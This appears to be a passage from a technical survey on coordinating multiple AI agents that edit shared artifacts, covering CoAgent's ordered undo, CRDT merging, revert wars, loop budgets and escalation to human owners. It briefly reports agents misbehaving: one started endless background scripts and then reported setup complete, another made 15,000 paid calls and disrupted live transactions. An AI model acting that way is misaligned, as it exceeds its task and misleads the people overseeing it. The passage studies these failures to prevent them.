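The guarantee applies only when every agent has finished and no notice is outstanding. Until then, other people and programs may see writes in the live artifact that CoAgent will later undo. Mraz and colleagues point out that a deployment through an outside service can reach users before any later task detects a conflict.

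Any order of ranks gives a correct result, but some orders make agents redo less work. A low-ranked agent never redoes work because of the others, so a long, expensive task should usually get a low rank and a short task a high one.

### Preparing to undo a write

CoAgent can rearrange writes only if it can undo them. The idea comes from *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which aimed to stop long database transactions from delaying short ones. It proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other transactions could run in between. If the saga can't finish, the database runs *compensating transactions* to amend what the saga has already done.

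Finding the right compensation afterwards can be difficult. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to language-model agents and used saved inputs, outputs and reasoning to decide what to reverse. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), SagaLLM relies on prompts to find the compensating operation and its inputs, so the model might make them up.

Before each write, CoAgent saves the data needed to undo it. Every tool that writes has three parts, which save this data, make the change, and restore the earlier state. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves the tables and their contents, because they no longer exist after the deletion. A tool that changes the number of replicas only has to save the old number. CoAgent discards the saved data once the agent commits.

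Undoing a write also affects agents that have read it. In *The Problem*, the first chapter of a 1987 database textbook, Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman explain that a database must cancel every transaction that read a value it has undone. These can force further cancellations, which they call a cascading abort. CoAgent avoids discarding whole tasks this way because the affected agents can repair their own work.

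*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises two further problems: some side effects can't be compensated at all, and reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with others that acted in between. CoAgent undoes interleaved writes from the highest rank down. It blocks an agent from sending an email or making a payment until every lower-ranked agent has committed, rather than trying to reverse such actions afterward.

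If a lower-ranked agent works for three hours, a higher-ranked agent's email has to wait that long, and if the lower-ranked agent hangs, the email may never go out. Developers should therefore limit how long each agent can run, and give low ranks to agents that send emails or make payments. Even undoing an action perfectly restores only the artifact it changed. For example, if an agent mistakenly shuts down half the replicas of a busy service, restarting them doesn't recover the requests that failed in the meantime.

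### What the protocol requires of agents

Lyu and colleagues prove that a run is serializable under three assumptions:

- **Individual success.** Each agent would succeed if it ran alone from a suitable starting state, and every serial order gives each agent such a state.
- **Registered tools.** Agents touch the artifact only through tools that declare what they read and write, and they deal with each notice before their next action.
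- **Correct repair.** A notified agent recognises whether the change matters to its plan, and revises exactly the work that depends on it.

The requirement for registered tools is hard to meet because agents decide what to read as they go. In a coding task studied by Mraz and colleagues, one agent removed an attribute that another agent's code needed only for debugging. The plan omitted this dependency, and nobody noticed it until the final tests failed. In CoAgent, each tool call declares its own reads and writes, so the system doesn't have to predict everything an agent will read, but it will miss any reads or writes that the tool leaves out. Such gaps can be large. According to Lyu and colleagues, S-Bus, which uses agents' web traffic to reconstruct what they have read, could not detect 74% of the reads in one coding workload.

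CoAgent doesn't give its working agents an unrestricted command line, because commands run there come with no declarations. The agents can ask a separate agent, the ToolSmith, for a new tool. The ToolSmith may read the target system but not change it, and it writes the declarations and the inverse for each tool. In a test on 71 Kubernetes fault tasks, the set of tools grew from zero to 25. Twelve of these could write, and all twelve had an inverse that ran.

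Agents with these tools completed 63 of the 71 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a command line, and they took 20% less time and cost 14% less. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tools themselves, which served as a checklist of things to examine. The result is therefore evidence that the restriction is practical, but not evidence about coordination.

Software should also keep track of which version each agent has read. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared two version checks on the same proposed database changes. Unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of cases when the model supplied the version number it had read, but in none when the software stored the number. Most of these unsafe writes got through because some models copied the number incorrectly.

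### The comparison of five methods

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks. They took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and five from AIOpsLab, in which agents repair faults on a Kubernetes cluster. Neither benchmark was built for several agents at once, so the researchers wrote a conflicting task to pair with each original. A run passed if its final state matched the result of doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

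All the agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. Each method had ten trials on each pair, for a total of 100. A trial failed if an agent had to start over five times in a row. The speeds and token counts below are relative to running the two agents one after the other.

| Method | Correct runs | Speed | Tokens | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | Reference | 1.00× | 1.00× | – |
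| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5× | About the same | Agents acted on stale views |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than 13% | 1.04× | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version checks | Far more than 13% | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | Within 5% of the reference | 1.4× | 1.15× | 5 misjudged notices in 100 trials |

Two agents can't double the speed unless their tasks take equally long, and here even uncoordinated agents were only about 1.5 times as fast. CoAgent kept most of that gain, while locks and version checks lost nearly all of it.

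In the canary case, running one agent at a time took 50.2 seconds. Without coordination, the agents took 31.8 seconds and left the faulty canary behind. With locks, they deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system cancelled B, which waited for A to finish before starting again, so the run took 53.1 seconds. With version checks, A's repairs invalidated B's first survey of the cluster, so B discarded about 32 seconds of work and the run took 63.7 seconds.

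With CoAgent, B received a notice as soon as A repaired `geo`. B read the image again, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected it with one command. B finished 6.4 seconds after A's repair, and the whole run took 32.8 seconds.

The test probably overstates CoAgent's advantage in everyday use, because the researchers designed every pair to conflict. When conflicts are rare, version checks seldom make an agent start over. The test also used a basic version check, which restarted the whole task without telling the agent what had changed. STORM, described earlier, sends a rejected agent the new contents and lets it keep much of its work. Lyu and colleagues did not compare CoAgent with this kind of check.

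Mraz and colleagues found a smaller gain from ordering conflicting work on one coding task, removing an outdated argument from the web framework Django. Running the parts in parallel without tracking their conflicts took about 40% less time than running them in sequence, but produced wrong results. The researchers then returned the failed plan to the planning model and asked it to find the missing dependencies. The improved plan succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as running the parts in sequence, while using a similar number of tokens. CoAgent detects conflicts as the agents work, so it doesn't need a failed attempt to find them.

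Mraz and colleagues also argue that serializability is too strict for long tasks in which agents start other agents. CoAgent doesn't contradict this, because its guarantee covers only peer agents and excludes those that another agent started.

### Whether agents judge the notices correctly

CoAgent's 5% shortfall came entirely from agents that received a notice and misjudged whether it affected their task. With only 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. The experiments never used more than two agents at a time, and misjudgments would matter more in larger groups. Four agents form six pairs, and if each pair had a conflict with an independent 5% chance of a misjudgment, about 26% of runs would contain at least one misjudgment.

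The choice of ranks can change how hard a judgment the notified agent has to make. In the canary case, the notice went from A to B, and B only had to see that the image it had copied was out of date. If B had the lower rank, A would learn that a new service existed and would have to decide whether to repair it. A saw the canary in the uncoordinated run and decided it was not its responsibility, so it might well make the same mistake again.

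Software can sometimes make this judgment instead. Zheng and colleagues tested agents' database actions while another program changed the same data. A version check blocked 80% of the 1,600 cases in which the change was harmless, which supports the view that most apparent conflicts don't matter. A rule that checked the conditions for the action, such as whether a set of data had passed validation, blocked none of these cases. It stopped every unsafe write that the conditions covered, but it let through all five hazards that the conditions omitted. Such rules suit a database action with a few known requirements better than a change to a large program, where nobody can list everything that matters.

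The content of a notice makes a large difference to whether an agent answers correctly after a file changes. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, gave agents 40 questions to answer from a folder of documents. The agents read a sentence containing a false fact, and the researchers then corrected the file. The table shows how often the agents answered correctly.

| What happened after the correction | GLM 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
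|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| The agent received an alert naming the file | 57.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| The agent had to view the old and new text | 77.5% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Software corrected or removed the old text in the agent's context | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The alerts helped mainly when they led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of 18 cases when it did so after an alert, and in 6 of 22 when it did not. CoAgent's notices include the new value, so they should work better than a bare alert, but they leave the old value in the agent's context.

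In this experiment, a system called Concord corrected the agent's context, which also used 46% fewer tokens than making the agent view both versions. Concord could complement CoAgent but not replace it, because it doesn't revise plans or decisions that an agent has already based on the old text. In the canary case, for example, B had already created a service from the old value. The agents in the Concord experiment only had to answer questions.

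Agents also need to know why a change matters. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and measured how often agents retried them. Agents that received only a notice of the version change and a possibly outdated copy of the data retried in 48.2% of cases. Providing the current data reduced this to 26.6%. Adding that a required condition no longer held reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. These were small open models, and larger ones would probably do better with the vague notices, but a specific notice such as "the approval for this change has been withdrawn" is only a few words longer than "version 18".

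### Conflicts of instruction

CoAgent's first assumption excludes the timeout conflict, because one agent wants 30 seconds and the other wants 60, and no serial order lets both succeed.

Running these two agents under CoAgent could hide the conflict. Suppose the agent that wants 30 has rank 1 and the agent that wants 60 has rank 2. Once both have written, the live timeout is 60. But the rank 1 agent doesn't see higher-ranked writes, so each time it checks the setting, it reads 30 and reports no problem. The reverting stops, but how long users wait now depends on ranks that a developer assigned for speed.

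The revert war resumes when the agents commit and start new sessions. The agent that wants 30 reads the live value of 60 and changes it back, and the other agent changes it to 60 again in its own next session. This happens even though each session is serializable. Each agent may change the timeout only once per session, so a monitor has to keep its record of writes across sessions to detect the war.

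The two agents that maintain the installation guide have compatible instructions, but CoAgent wouldn't get both commands into the guide either. If the Linux agent goes first and the Windows agent then replaces its command, the guide contains only the Windows command. Running the agents one after the other would produce the same guide, so the result counts as correct under serializability.

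## Merging edits automatically with conflict-free data types

Unlike CoAgent, which assigns its agents an order and repairs whatever happens out of order, developers can design a shared artifact so that the order of edits doesn't affect the result. Each agent can then edit its own copy at any time, and software merges the copies without locks or rejected writes. Data structures that work this way are called *conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs). They can keep simultaneous edits from erasing one another, but most still let one agent revert another's edits.

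### What a CRDT guarantees

Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro (2018), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, define a CRDT as a data type with two properties: any copy can accept an edit without coordinating with the others, and any two copies that have received the same edits hold the same value.

In a state-based CRDT, each copy sends its whole state to the others, which merge it into their own. Let $x \sqcup y$ be the result of merging states $x$ and $y$. Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, showed that the copies converge if every edit eventually reaches every copy and the merge is:

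- commutative, $x \sqcup y = y \sqcup x$, so the order in which states arrive doesn't matter;
- associative, $(x \sqcup y) \sqcup z = x \sqcup (y \sqcup z)$, so a copy can receive two states separately or already merged;
- idempotent, $x \sqcup x = x$, so receiving the same state twice does no harm.

Edits must also move the state in only one direction, so that merging the old state into the new one changes nothing. Otherwise, an outdated copy that arrives late could undo a newer edit.

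*Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) points out that even a counter needs a special design. If two agents count failed tests and merge their totals by adding them, a message that arrives twice inflates the result. The usual solution is to give each agent its own entry, keep the larger value of each entry when merging, and sum the entries to get the total.

### A set, a setting and a text

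A *grow-only set* lets agents add entries but not remove them, and merging two copies takes their union. If one copy lists a login bug and a slow search, and another lists the slow search and a broken link, the merged list has all three problems. Union meets all three conditions, and an edit can only make the set larger.

A *last-writer-wins register* holds one value and a timestamp. Merging keeps the value with the later timestamp, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Suppose agent 1 sets a timeout to 30 and agent 2 sets it to 60 a second later, before either has seen the other's write. Both copies end up at 60, and agent 1's write disappears without an error. If agent 1's clock runs five minutes fast, its 30 wins instead, and agent 2 can't change the value for the next five minutes. A *multi-value register* avoids silent losses by keeping both values when neither writer had seen the other's write.

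For text, *Collaborative Text Editing with Eg-walker* (2024) explains that CRDTs identify each character by a unique ID instead of its position. Suppose the text is "colr". Agent 1 inserts the missing "o", while agent 2 adds an "s" at the end. Once agent 1's edit is applied, inserting the "s" at position 5 would produce "colosr", but inserting it after the "r" produces "colors". In a simple design, the state is a set of characters, each with the ID of the character before it, and a set of deleted IDs. To merge two copies, the system takes the union of each set and uses a fixed rule to order characters inserted at the same place.

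If both agents insert the missing "o" in "colr", the merge keeps both letters because they have different IDs. Every copy then contains "coloor", which neither agent wrote.

### How CodeCRDT's agents shared a file

Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, tested text merging on agents that built small web applications. One agent wrote an outline with unfinished parts marked TODO, and up to five others filled them in. The agents sent no messages. They watched the shared text for changes, so that they could skip finished parts and use the names that others had defined. They claimed parts as follows:

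1. An agent looks in a shared table for a part with no owner.
2. It writes its name in the owner field, which is a last-writer-wins register.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds for rival claims to arrive.
4. If the field still contains its name, it starts work. Otherwise, it tries again.

Pugachev argues that at most one agent can win each part, but this assumes that rival claims arrive before step 4. The median update took 50 milliseconds, and 5% took more than 200, so two agents could sometimes start the same part. This limit applies to CRDTs in general. Preguiça and colleagues give the example of an auction, which can collect bids without coordination but needs global agreement to choose a single winner.

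The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and six tasks, with 50 runs in parallel and 50 in sequence for each, or 600 in total.

| Task | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
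| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

Parallel work was 13.1% slower overall. In the three tasks that slowed down, more than half of the parts depended on data that other parts set up. Pugachev attributes the slowdowns to parallel agents writing more code, since they took less time per character in five of the six tasks. That is a weak defence, because users want a working application rather than more characters. Some of the extra code may still have been useful. A model that scored the results rated the parallel versions 25% higher for performance, but 7.7% lower for code quality.

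The copies of the text converged in every run, but it is much less clear how often the edits clashed in meaning. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5–10% had problems such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types. But the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average out to 5–10%.

### A later test with file claims

Newer models have since replaced Sonnet 4.5. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) tested pairs of agents on a larger task, a financial ledger with at least 15 files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the code on a scale from 0 to 1, including code it had written itself. The table shows average scores, with the number of runs in brackets.

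| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.544 (32) | 0.530 (35) |
| Two agents in separate folders, combined at the end | 0.456 (12) | 0.383 (12) |
| Two agents in a shared CRDT folder | 0.575 (11) | 0.657 (7) |
| Shared folder and instructions to cooperate | 0.588 (7) | 0.579 (6) |
| Shared folder, instructions, and tools for claims and messages | 0.669 (14) | 0.662 (17) |

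Separate folders did worst because the final step kept only the later version of any file that both agents had written. A Git merge would have reported those conflicts.

Cho and Lee conclude that explicit coordination matters more than the CRDT. The Sonnet scores support this, but the Haiku scores don't, since adding claims and messages to the shared folder barely raised them. With so few runs, even Sonnet's gain from these tools could be chance. Sonnet's score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

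AgentRoom's server grants each file claim to one agent, which avoids the gap in CodeCRDT's method. In one run of an alternative version, two agents announced their claims in a chat at the same time, neither noticed the conflict, and the result scored 0.088. Agents could still edit files they had not claimed, and runs with such edits scored slightly higher on average. Cho and Lee suggest that these edits often got a stalled project moving again, for example by fixing a teammate's bug.

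### Making the agent a participant in the document

CRDTs are common in editors that let several people type at once. An agent can undermine the automatic merging if it treats the document as an ordinary file. The software company Sim at first had its agent replace the whole document every time the model produced more text, which erased whatever people had just typed.

Comparing the agent's text with the live document would not have solved the problem. A sentence that a colleague had just added would look like a difference to remove, so the agent would revert it without ever having read it. Sim's solution works like this:

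1. When the agent starts writing, the editor makes a private copy of the document.
2. As the model produces text, the editor works out the smallest change that would bring the private copy up to date.
3. The editor applies only that change to the live document, as if another person had typed it.

Because nobody else edits the private copy, the differences contain only the agent's changes. Sim also keeps these changes out of people's undo history, so pressing "undo" doesn't accidentally revert the agent's work.

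In one test, the agent deleted a paragraph while a person was editing it. Sim's developers expected to lose the person's new text, but it moved to a nearby paragraph. That is better than losing it, although the text may make little sense outside its original paragraph.

*AI agents as CRDT peers* (Willis, 2026) describes an agent with its own visible cursor. When the agent searches for a passage, it receives a reference based on character IDs, so it can still find the right place after other people edit the document. Macro's *Agents Attacking Documents with CRDTs* describes several small agents editing one document in a similar way.

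These designs prevent lost updates, but an agent may still rewrite a long section from an outdated snapshot while someone is working on it. "CRDTs converge; they do not coordinate" (*CRDTs are not enough when your coworker is an agent*). One precaution is to let people choose when the agent acts. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) describes a system in which people can call on an agent by tagging it in a comment.

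### When the copies agree but the agents don't

Suppose the disputed timeout is in a last-writer-wins register, and every write reaches all copies immediately:

| Step | Write | Timestamp | Value in every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 sets 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | Agent 2 reads 30 and sets 60 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 | Agent 1 reads 60 and sets 30 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | Agent 2 reads 30 and sets 60 | 4 | 60 |

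Every copy agrees at every step, yet the revert war never ends. The timestamp always increases, so the register also meets the condition that edits move its state in one direction, even though its value goes back and forth. A monitor that hashes the setting should therefore leave out the timestamp, or it will never find a repeat.

A multi-value register doesn't help, because each agent has seen the value it replaces. If the agents wrote at the same moment, the register would show both 30 and 60 and make the disagreement visible, but only until the next write replaced them.

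Shapiro and colleagues explain that eventual consistency means copies reach the same final value "if clients stop submitting updates". Agents with conflicting instructions keep submitting them, because the guarantee is only about whether the copies match, and an agent can still reject the value they share.

### Edits that merge cleanly but break a rule

CRDTs also can't enforce a rule that depends on several edits. Suppose two services share a machine with 16 GB of memory, and each has a limit of 6 GB. Agent 1 sees 4 GB free and raises the first service's limit to 10 GB. Before seeing that edit, Agent 2 does the same for the second service. The edits change different settings, so they merge without conflict, but the limits now add up to 20 GB, more than the machine has.

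For limits like this, Preguiça and colleagues describe a technique called *escrow*, which divides the spare amount between the agents in advance. Each agent could add up to 2 GB without asking the other, but would need some of the other's share to add more, so the total could never exceed 16 GB.

Escrow works for quantities but not for most rules that code must satisfy. In Cho and Lee's example, two agents insert incompatible versions of a function's first line at the same place. Both versions survive the merge, and the program no longer compiles.

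### Letting agents only add

A grow-only set prevents revert wars because no agent can remove what another has added. It suits lists of findings, bug reports and completed tasks, where one agent's entry rarely makes another agent's entry wrong.

Suppose each agent's instructions only require the set to contain certain entries. Let $R_i$ be the entries that agent $i$ requires. The agent accepts any set that includes $R_i$, so all the agents accept any set that includes

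$$R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n.$$

If this union has $N$ entries and the agents add only what is missing, they finish after at most $N$ additions, whatever order they work in. The installation guide could work this way, with the Linux and Windows agents adding commands but never replacing them.

When agents can only add to a shared list, some of what they read also stays true. If an agent sees three approvals, the list will still contain at least three however long the agent takes to act. *The Free Termination Property of Queries Over Time* (2025) studies such questions, including whether a set has reached a certain size. An agent that sees no objections can't assume this will still be true when it acts, because someone may add one at any moment.

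The method fails when an artifact can have only one value. If one agent requests a timeout of 30 and another requests 60, a list can hold both requests, but the service still needs one number. Agents can also loop without reverting anything, for example by replying endlessly to each other's comments.

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) uses an add-only design for agents' shared memory. If one agent records a deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March, the system keeps both and reports a conflict. Software can then choose one or decline to choose, but it can't alter what was recorded. On 282 questions about conflicting facts, this method and keeping only the latest value both scored 97.5%. When the system declined to answer close cases, accuracy fell to 64.9%, while wrong answers fell only from about 2.5% to 2.1%. Declining gained little because the latest fact was usually right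 in that test.

Keeping both values was more useful when agents could check them before acting. In a simulated task, agents that checked both values first always succeeded, while those that saw only one value succeeded 60% of the time and otherwise acted on a wrong belief. Volkov and colleagues found that a plain list of the conflicting values worked as well as their system.

### What is lost when nothing can be deleted

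An agent that adds a password to a grow-only set can't remove it. Even if someone deletes the password from one copy by hand, the next merge with another copy restores it, so they would have to delete it from every copy at once.

A *two-phase set* allows deletion by keeping a second grow-only set for deleted entries. An entry is visible if it is in the set of additions but not in the set of deletions. Each entry can therefore appear once and disappear once, so agents can't repeatedly add and delete it. However, a deletion always overrides additions of the same entry, even if the deletion was a mistake. A language model could also get around a deletion by adding the same point in different words.

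StateFuse handles corrections by adding a *retraction*, which marks an earlier claim as withdrawn. A retraction can cover every claim with the same content, including copies that arrive later. Deciding what counts as the same content requires a fixed rule, which is easy to write for dates but hard for paragraphs.

The record also keeps growing. *You don't need CRDTs for collaborative experiences* explains that CRDTs usually have to remember deletions, because deleted items could otherwise return, so their size depends on the number of edits as well as the current content. StateFuse can compact its record by keeping only what affects the current view, but this loses some of the history. For agents, a long list of old findings also takes up context and may include advice that no longer applies.

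Add-only designs work better for notes about a program than for its code. A list can contain two opinions about how a function should work, but the program usually needs one working version, so someone has to replace the old code.

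## Stopping a loop and settling the dispute

Agents can start a revert war even on a well-designed artifact, for example after someone changes one agent's instructions. The person responsible for the artifact should then take five steps, in this order:

1. Halt the edits to the disputed material.
2. Choose a state to leave in place for now.
3. Find the cause.
4. Decide what should happen.
5. Record the decision where every agent will read it.

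Choosing a temporary state comes before finding the cause because an investigation may take hours, and people have to use the artifact in the meantime.

### Halting the edits

The safest way to halt a revert war is to block writes to the disputed setting, function or paragraph and leave everything else open. Shutting down an agent is more drastic and may not work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an owner who panicked and took down one of two agents that seemed to be answering each other endlessly, although a person had been prompting them every few messages. In a later test, an agent that had to monitor a file started two background scripts that would run forever, then reported that the setup was complete. Ending that agent's session might not have stopped the scripts, whereas a block on writes also covers scripts and scheduled jobs.

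An agent may keep retrying a write that fails, so the error message should give the specific reason, such as "this setting is frozen until its owner decides". Zheng and colleagues found that agents retried blocked actions far less often when they knew exactly what had changed.

### Wikipedia's three-revert rule

A person can't watch every artifact, so software needs a rule for when to stop the agents. The best-known rule for people is the *three-revert rule* in Wikipedia's edit warring policy, which says an editor must not make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. Undoing part of an edit counts as a revert, and the reverts don't have to involve the same material. Several edits in a row by the same person count as one revert. Administrators often block editors who break the rule, usually for 24 hours the first time.

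The policy doesn't entitle anyone to three reverts a day. Administrators can act against an editor who makes fewer, or who waits just over 24 hours before making the fourth. On contentious topics, they can lower the limit to one revert. An editor can also face a complete ban on reverting.

A temporary block works less well on agents than on people, because a person may learn from it, but an agent with unchanged instructions will resume the revert war when the block ends. Wikipedia counts the reverts from all of a person's accounts together. A limit for agents should do the same for all of an owner's agents and sessions, because otherwise every new session would allow three more reverts.

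### Budgets and what loops have cost

A budget limits how many steps, tokens or dollars an agent can use. Software has to enforce it, because an agent stuck in a loop can spend a lot before anyone sees the bill. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such case from a report by Google and Mandiant. According to *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), the agent was correcting a financial company's ledger when it hit a corrupted value that its tool couldn't process. It made over 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupted live transactions.

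A budget that refills automatically also won't stop a loop. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports on an agent that spent $1,000 in one weekend. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, explains that the agent's account charged its owner's card another $1,000 whenever it ran out.

Those cases each involved a single agent, but tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (2026) describes two agents that passed the same conversation back and forth for 11 days. The system had originally cost $127 a week, and the bill reached $47,000 before anyone noticed. One dashboard counted transfers and the other counted tasks received, so both looked healthy. The figures call for some caution because the original account also promoted its author's product, as the machine-learning tools company ZenML points out.

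A loop can also use too few tokens for a budget to stop it. In *Agents of Chaos*, someone who didn't own the agents told two of them to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The two agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or less than 7,000 a day, so a budget large enough for ordinary work would not have stopped them.

None of these loops was a revert war. In a revert war, each session may make one short edit and finish normally, so a limit on each session would never take effect. The budget has to cover all of an agent's sessions over a day or longer.

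### Finding programs without an effective limit

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for agent programs that could loop forever. Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyses source code without running it. It maps how model calls, tools and agents can trigger one another, finds the circular paths, and checks whether a fixed limit covers each one. A program that stops only when the model no longer requests tools fails this check, because the model might keep requesting them.

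In July 2026, the team reported that IAL-Scan had produced 74 findings across 6,549 repositories. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Fourteen were conversations among several agents with no limit on the number of turns. Another was in an assistant published by NVIDIA that queries the model again whenever it returns an empty answer, with no limit on retries.

Common agent frameworks already offer limits, but developers can leave them out or put them in the wrong place. For example, a limit on one agent's turns doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting the agent.

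The 47 projects make up only 0.7% of those scanned, though this is probably an underestimate. The tool analyses only Python programs built with one of eight frameworks, and the researchers confirmed seven more loops that it missed.

IAL-Scan finds loops within one program, so it can't find revert wars between separately owned agents. In the war over a service's timeout, neither agent's program needs to contain a loop, because each makes one edit and stops, and only the shared setting connects them. Hou and colleagues also exclude cases in which the code looks sound but the agents make no progress, which would include those caused by contradictory instructions.

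### Hop counts and marks of origin

A *hop count* limits the length of a chain of automatic actions. Each message or edit carries a number one higher than the number on whatever triggered it, and agents ignore any message or edit whose number has reached the limit. Internet packets carry a similar counter so that a routing error can't keep them circulating forever.

A hop count works less well when each message triggers several more. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) calls this "sorcerer's apprentice mode". If each message triggers two others, a limit of ten hops still allows 2,046 automatic messages.

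A *mark of origin* shows that a program produced something, so that other programs don't respond to it. Moore's recommendations (RFC 3834) use this kind of mark to stop out-of-office notices from answering each other. An automatic reply should carry the field `Auto-Submitted: auto-replied`, and programs should not reply to a message with this field.

Moore adds other safeguards in case a program ignores the mark. A program should send the same absence notice to the same person at most once in seven days. Automatic replies can also have an empty return address, which programs must not answer. These measures limit the damage from a loop, but they can't prevent deliberate attacks, because senders can easily forge e-mail addresses.

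GitHub applies a similar rule to workflows, the automatic jobs that run when something changes in a repository. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, a change that a workflow makes with the repository's built-in access token usually doesn't start another workflow. If a workflow opens or updates a pull request, any resulting workflows wait until someone with write access approves them. Giving the workflow a different token removes this protection.

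Marks are less reliable when the model has to check them itself. Aident's *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?* suggests instructing the agent to look for a mark before it responds to a comment. This may help, but the model could overlook the instruction. Devin, another coding agent, instead has a setting that makes it ignore all comments from bots by default, and only an organisation's administrators can change it.

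An agent that ignores all bots also misses useful reviews. *Autonomous PR Review Loop* describes a compromise in which a coding agent responds to three named review bots but never to its own comments. The agent handles at most one request per commit and hands the problem to a person after three rounds.

### Who wins under each rule

Suppose the timeout starts at 30, the value agent 1 requires, and agent 2 changes it to 60. The agents then take turns undoing each other's edits, and each session uses ten tool calls. The table shows how many edits they make before each rule stops them, and which value remains.

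| Rule | Agents wake every ten minutes | Agents wake when the setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| At most three reverts per agent per day | 7 edits, leaving 60 | 7 edits, leaving 60 |
| Freeze after three returns to an earlier value in a day | 4 edits, leaving 30 | 4 edits, leaving 30 |
| 50 tool calls per session | Never stops | Never stops |
| 500 tool calls per agent per day | 100 edits, leaving 30 | 100 edits, leaving 30 |
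| Hop limit of ten | Never stops | 11 edits, leaving 60 |
| Automatic edits don't wake other agents | Never stops | 1 edit, leaving 60 |

A limit on each agent's reverts can favor whoever edited last. Here that is agent 2, which started the war. Its first edit doesn't restore an earlier value, so it doesn't count as a revert. Agent 1 therefore uses up its three reverts while agent 2 still has one left.

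A limit counted per artifact avoids part of this problem because it applies no matter which agent makes each edit. It also stops slower wars. If each agent checks the timeout twice a day, neither makes more than three reverts in a day, but together they return it to an earlier value three times. Even this limit wouldn't stop a war as slow as the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot.

The artifact limit still leaves one agent's value in place when it takes effect. A limit of three returns leaves 30, but a limit of two would have left 60. A person or a fixed rule should therefore choose the temporary state, rather than keeping the latest edit by default. The limit also lets someone trigger a freeze deliberately.

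Hop counts and marks of origin don't stop agents that wake on a schedule, because those agents respond to the value they read, not to another agent's message. The daily budget stops them only after about eight hours, and it also halts any other work they do. The war can restart the next day when the budget renews.

### A disputed timeout from alarm to ruling

Suppose the service freezes any setting that returns to an earlier value three times in a day. At 9:00, agent 2 changes the timeout from 30 to 60. Agent 1 restores 30 at 9:05, agent 2 restores 60 at 9:10, and agent 1 restores 30 at 9:15. That is the third return, so the editing tool rejects further changes to the timeout and alerts the engineer on duty. The agents can continue their other work.

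The engineer first chooses a temporary value. The value from before the dispute is usually a good choice, because the service was already running with it. Here that is 30, though 60 might do less harm for a day if an important slow report were due that evening. For code, the equivalent is usually the last version that passed its tests. Aident recommends examining each edit before reverting anything, because the first may have been a real fix and the later ones unnecessary.

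To find the cause, the engineer then checks the logs, which show that each agent read the current value before changing it. On a copy of the service, the agents keep changing the timeout even when they run one at a time, so timing is not the cause. The engineer confirms from their instructions that one must keep the value at 30 and the other at 60.

Only the owners can settle this, so the engineer asks them what each value is for and what would happen if it changed. One owner wants users to wait no more than 30 seconds for a web page. The other needs 60 seconds because a monthly report takes 45 seconds to run. They agree to use separate timeouts for web pages and reports. If the service allowed only one value, one owner would have to give way.

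The engineer updates both agents' instructions and writes a rule beside the settings: "Web pages: 30 seconds. Reports: 60 seconds, because the monthly report takes 45. Agreed by both owners on 9 March. Ask the service owner before changing either." The engineer then runs each agent on a copy with the new settings. Neither agent changes anything, so the engineer lifts the freeze.

### The same steps for a timing conflict

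In the earlier example of two files that must contain the same name, the names swap whenever both agents act at the same moment. Each agent changes only its own file, so it undoes only its own edits. Wikipedia's rule exempts such self-reverts, but a limit that counts all reverts to an artifact includes them. The first file changes from foo to bar, back to foo, back to bar and back to foo, and this third return to an earlier name freezes both files.

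Either name is acceptable, so the engineer doesn't need to ask the owners. The engineer lets agent 1 take one turn alone. Agent 1 reads the name bar in the second file and writes it in the first. Agent 2 then takes a turn, finds that the names match, and changes nothing, which confirms that timing was the cause.

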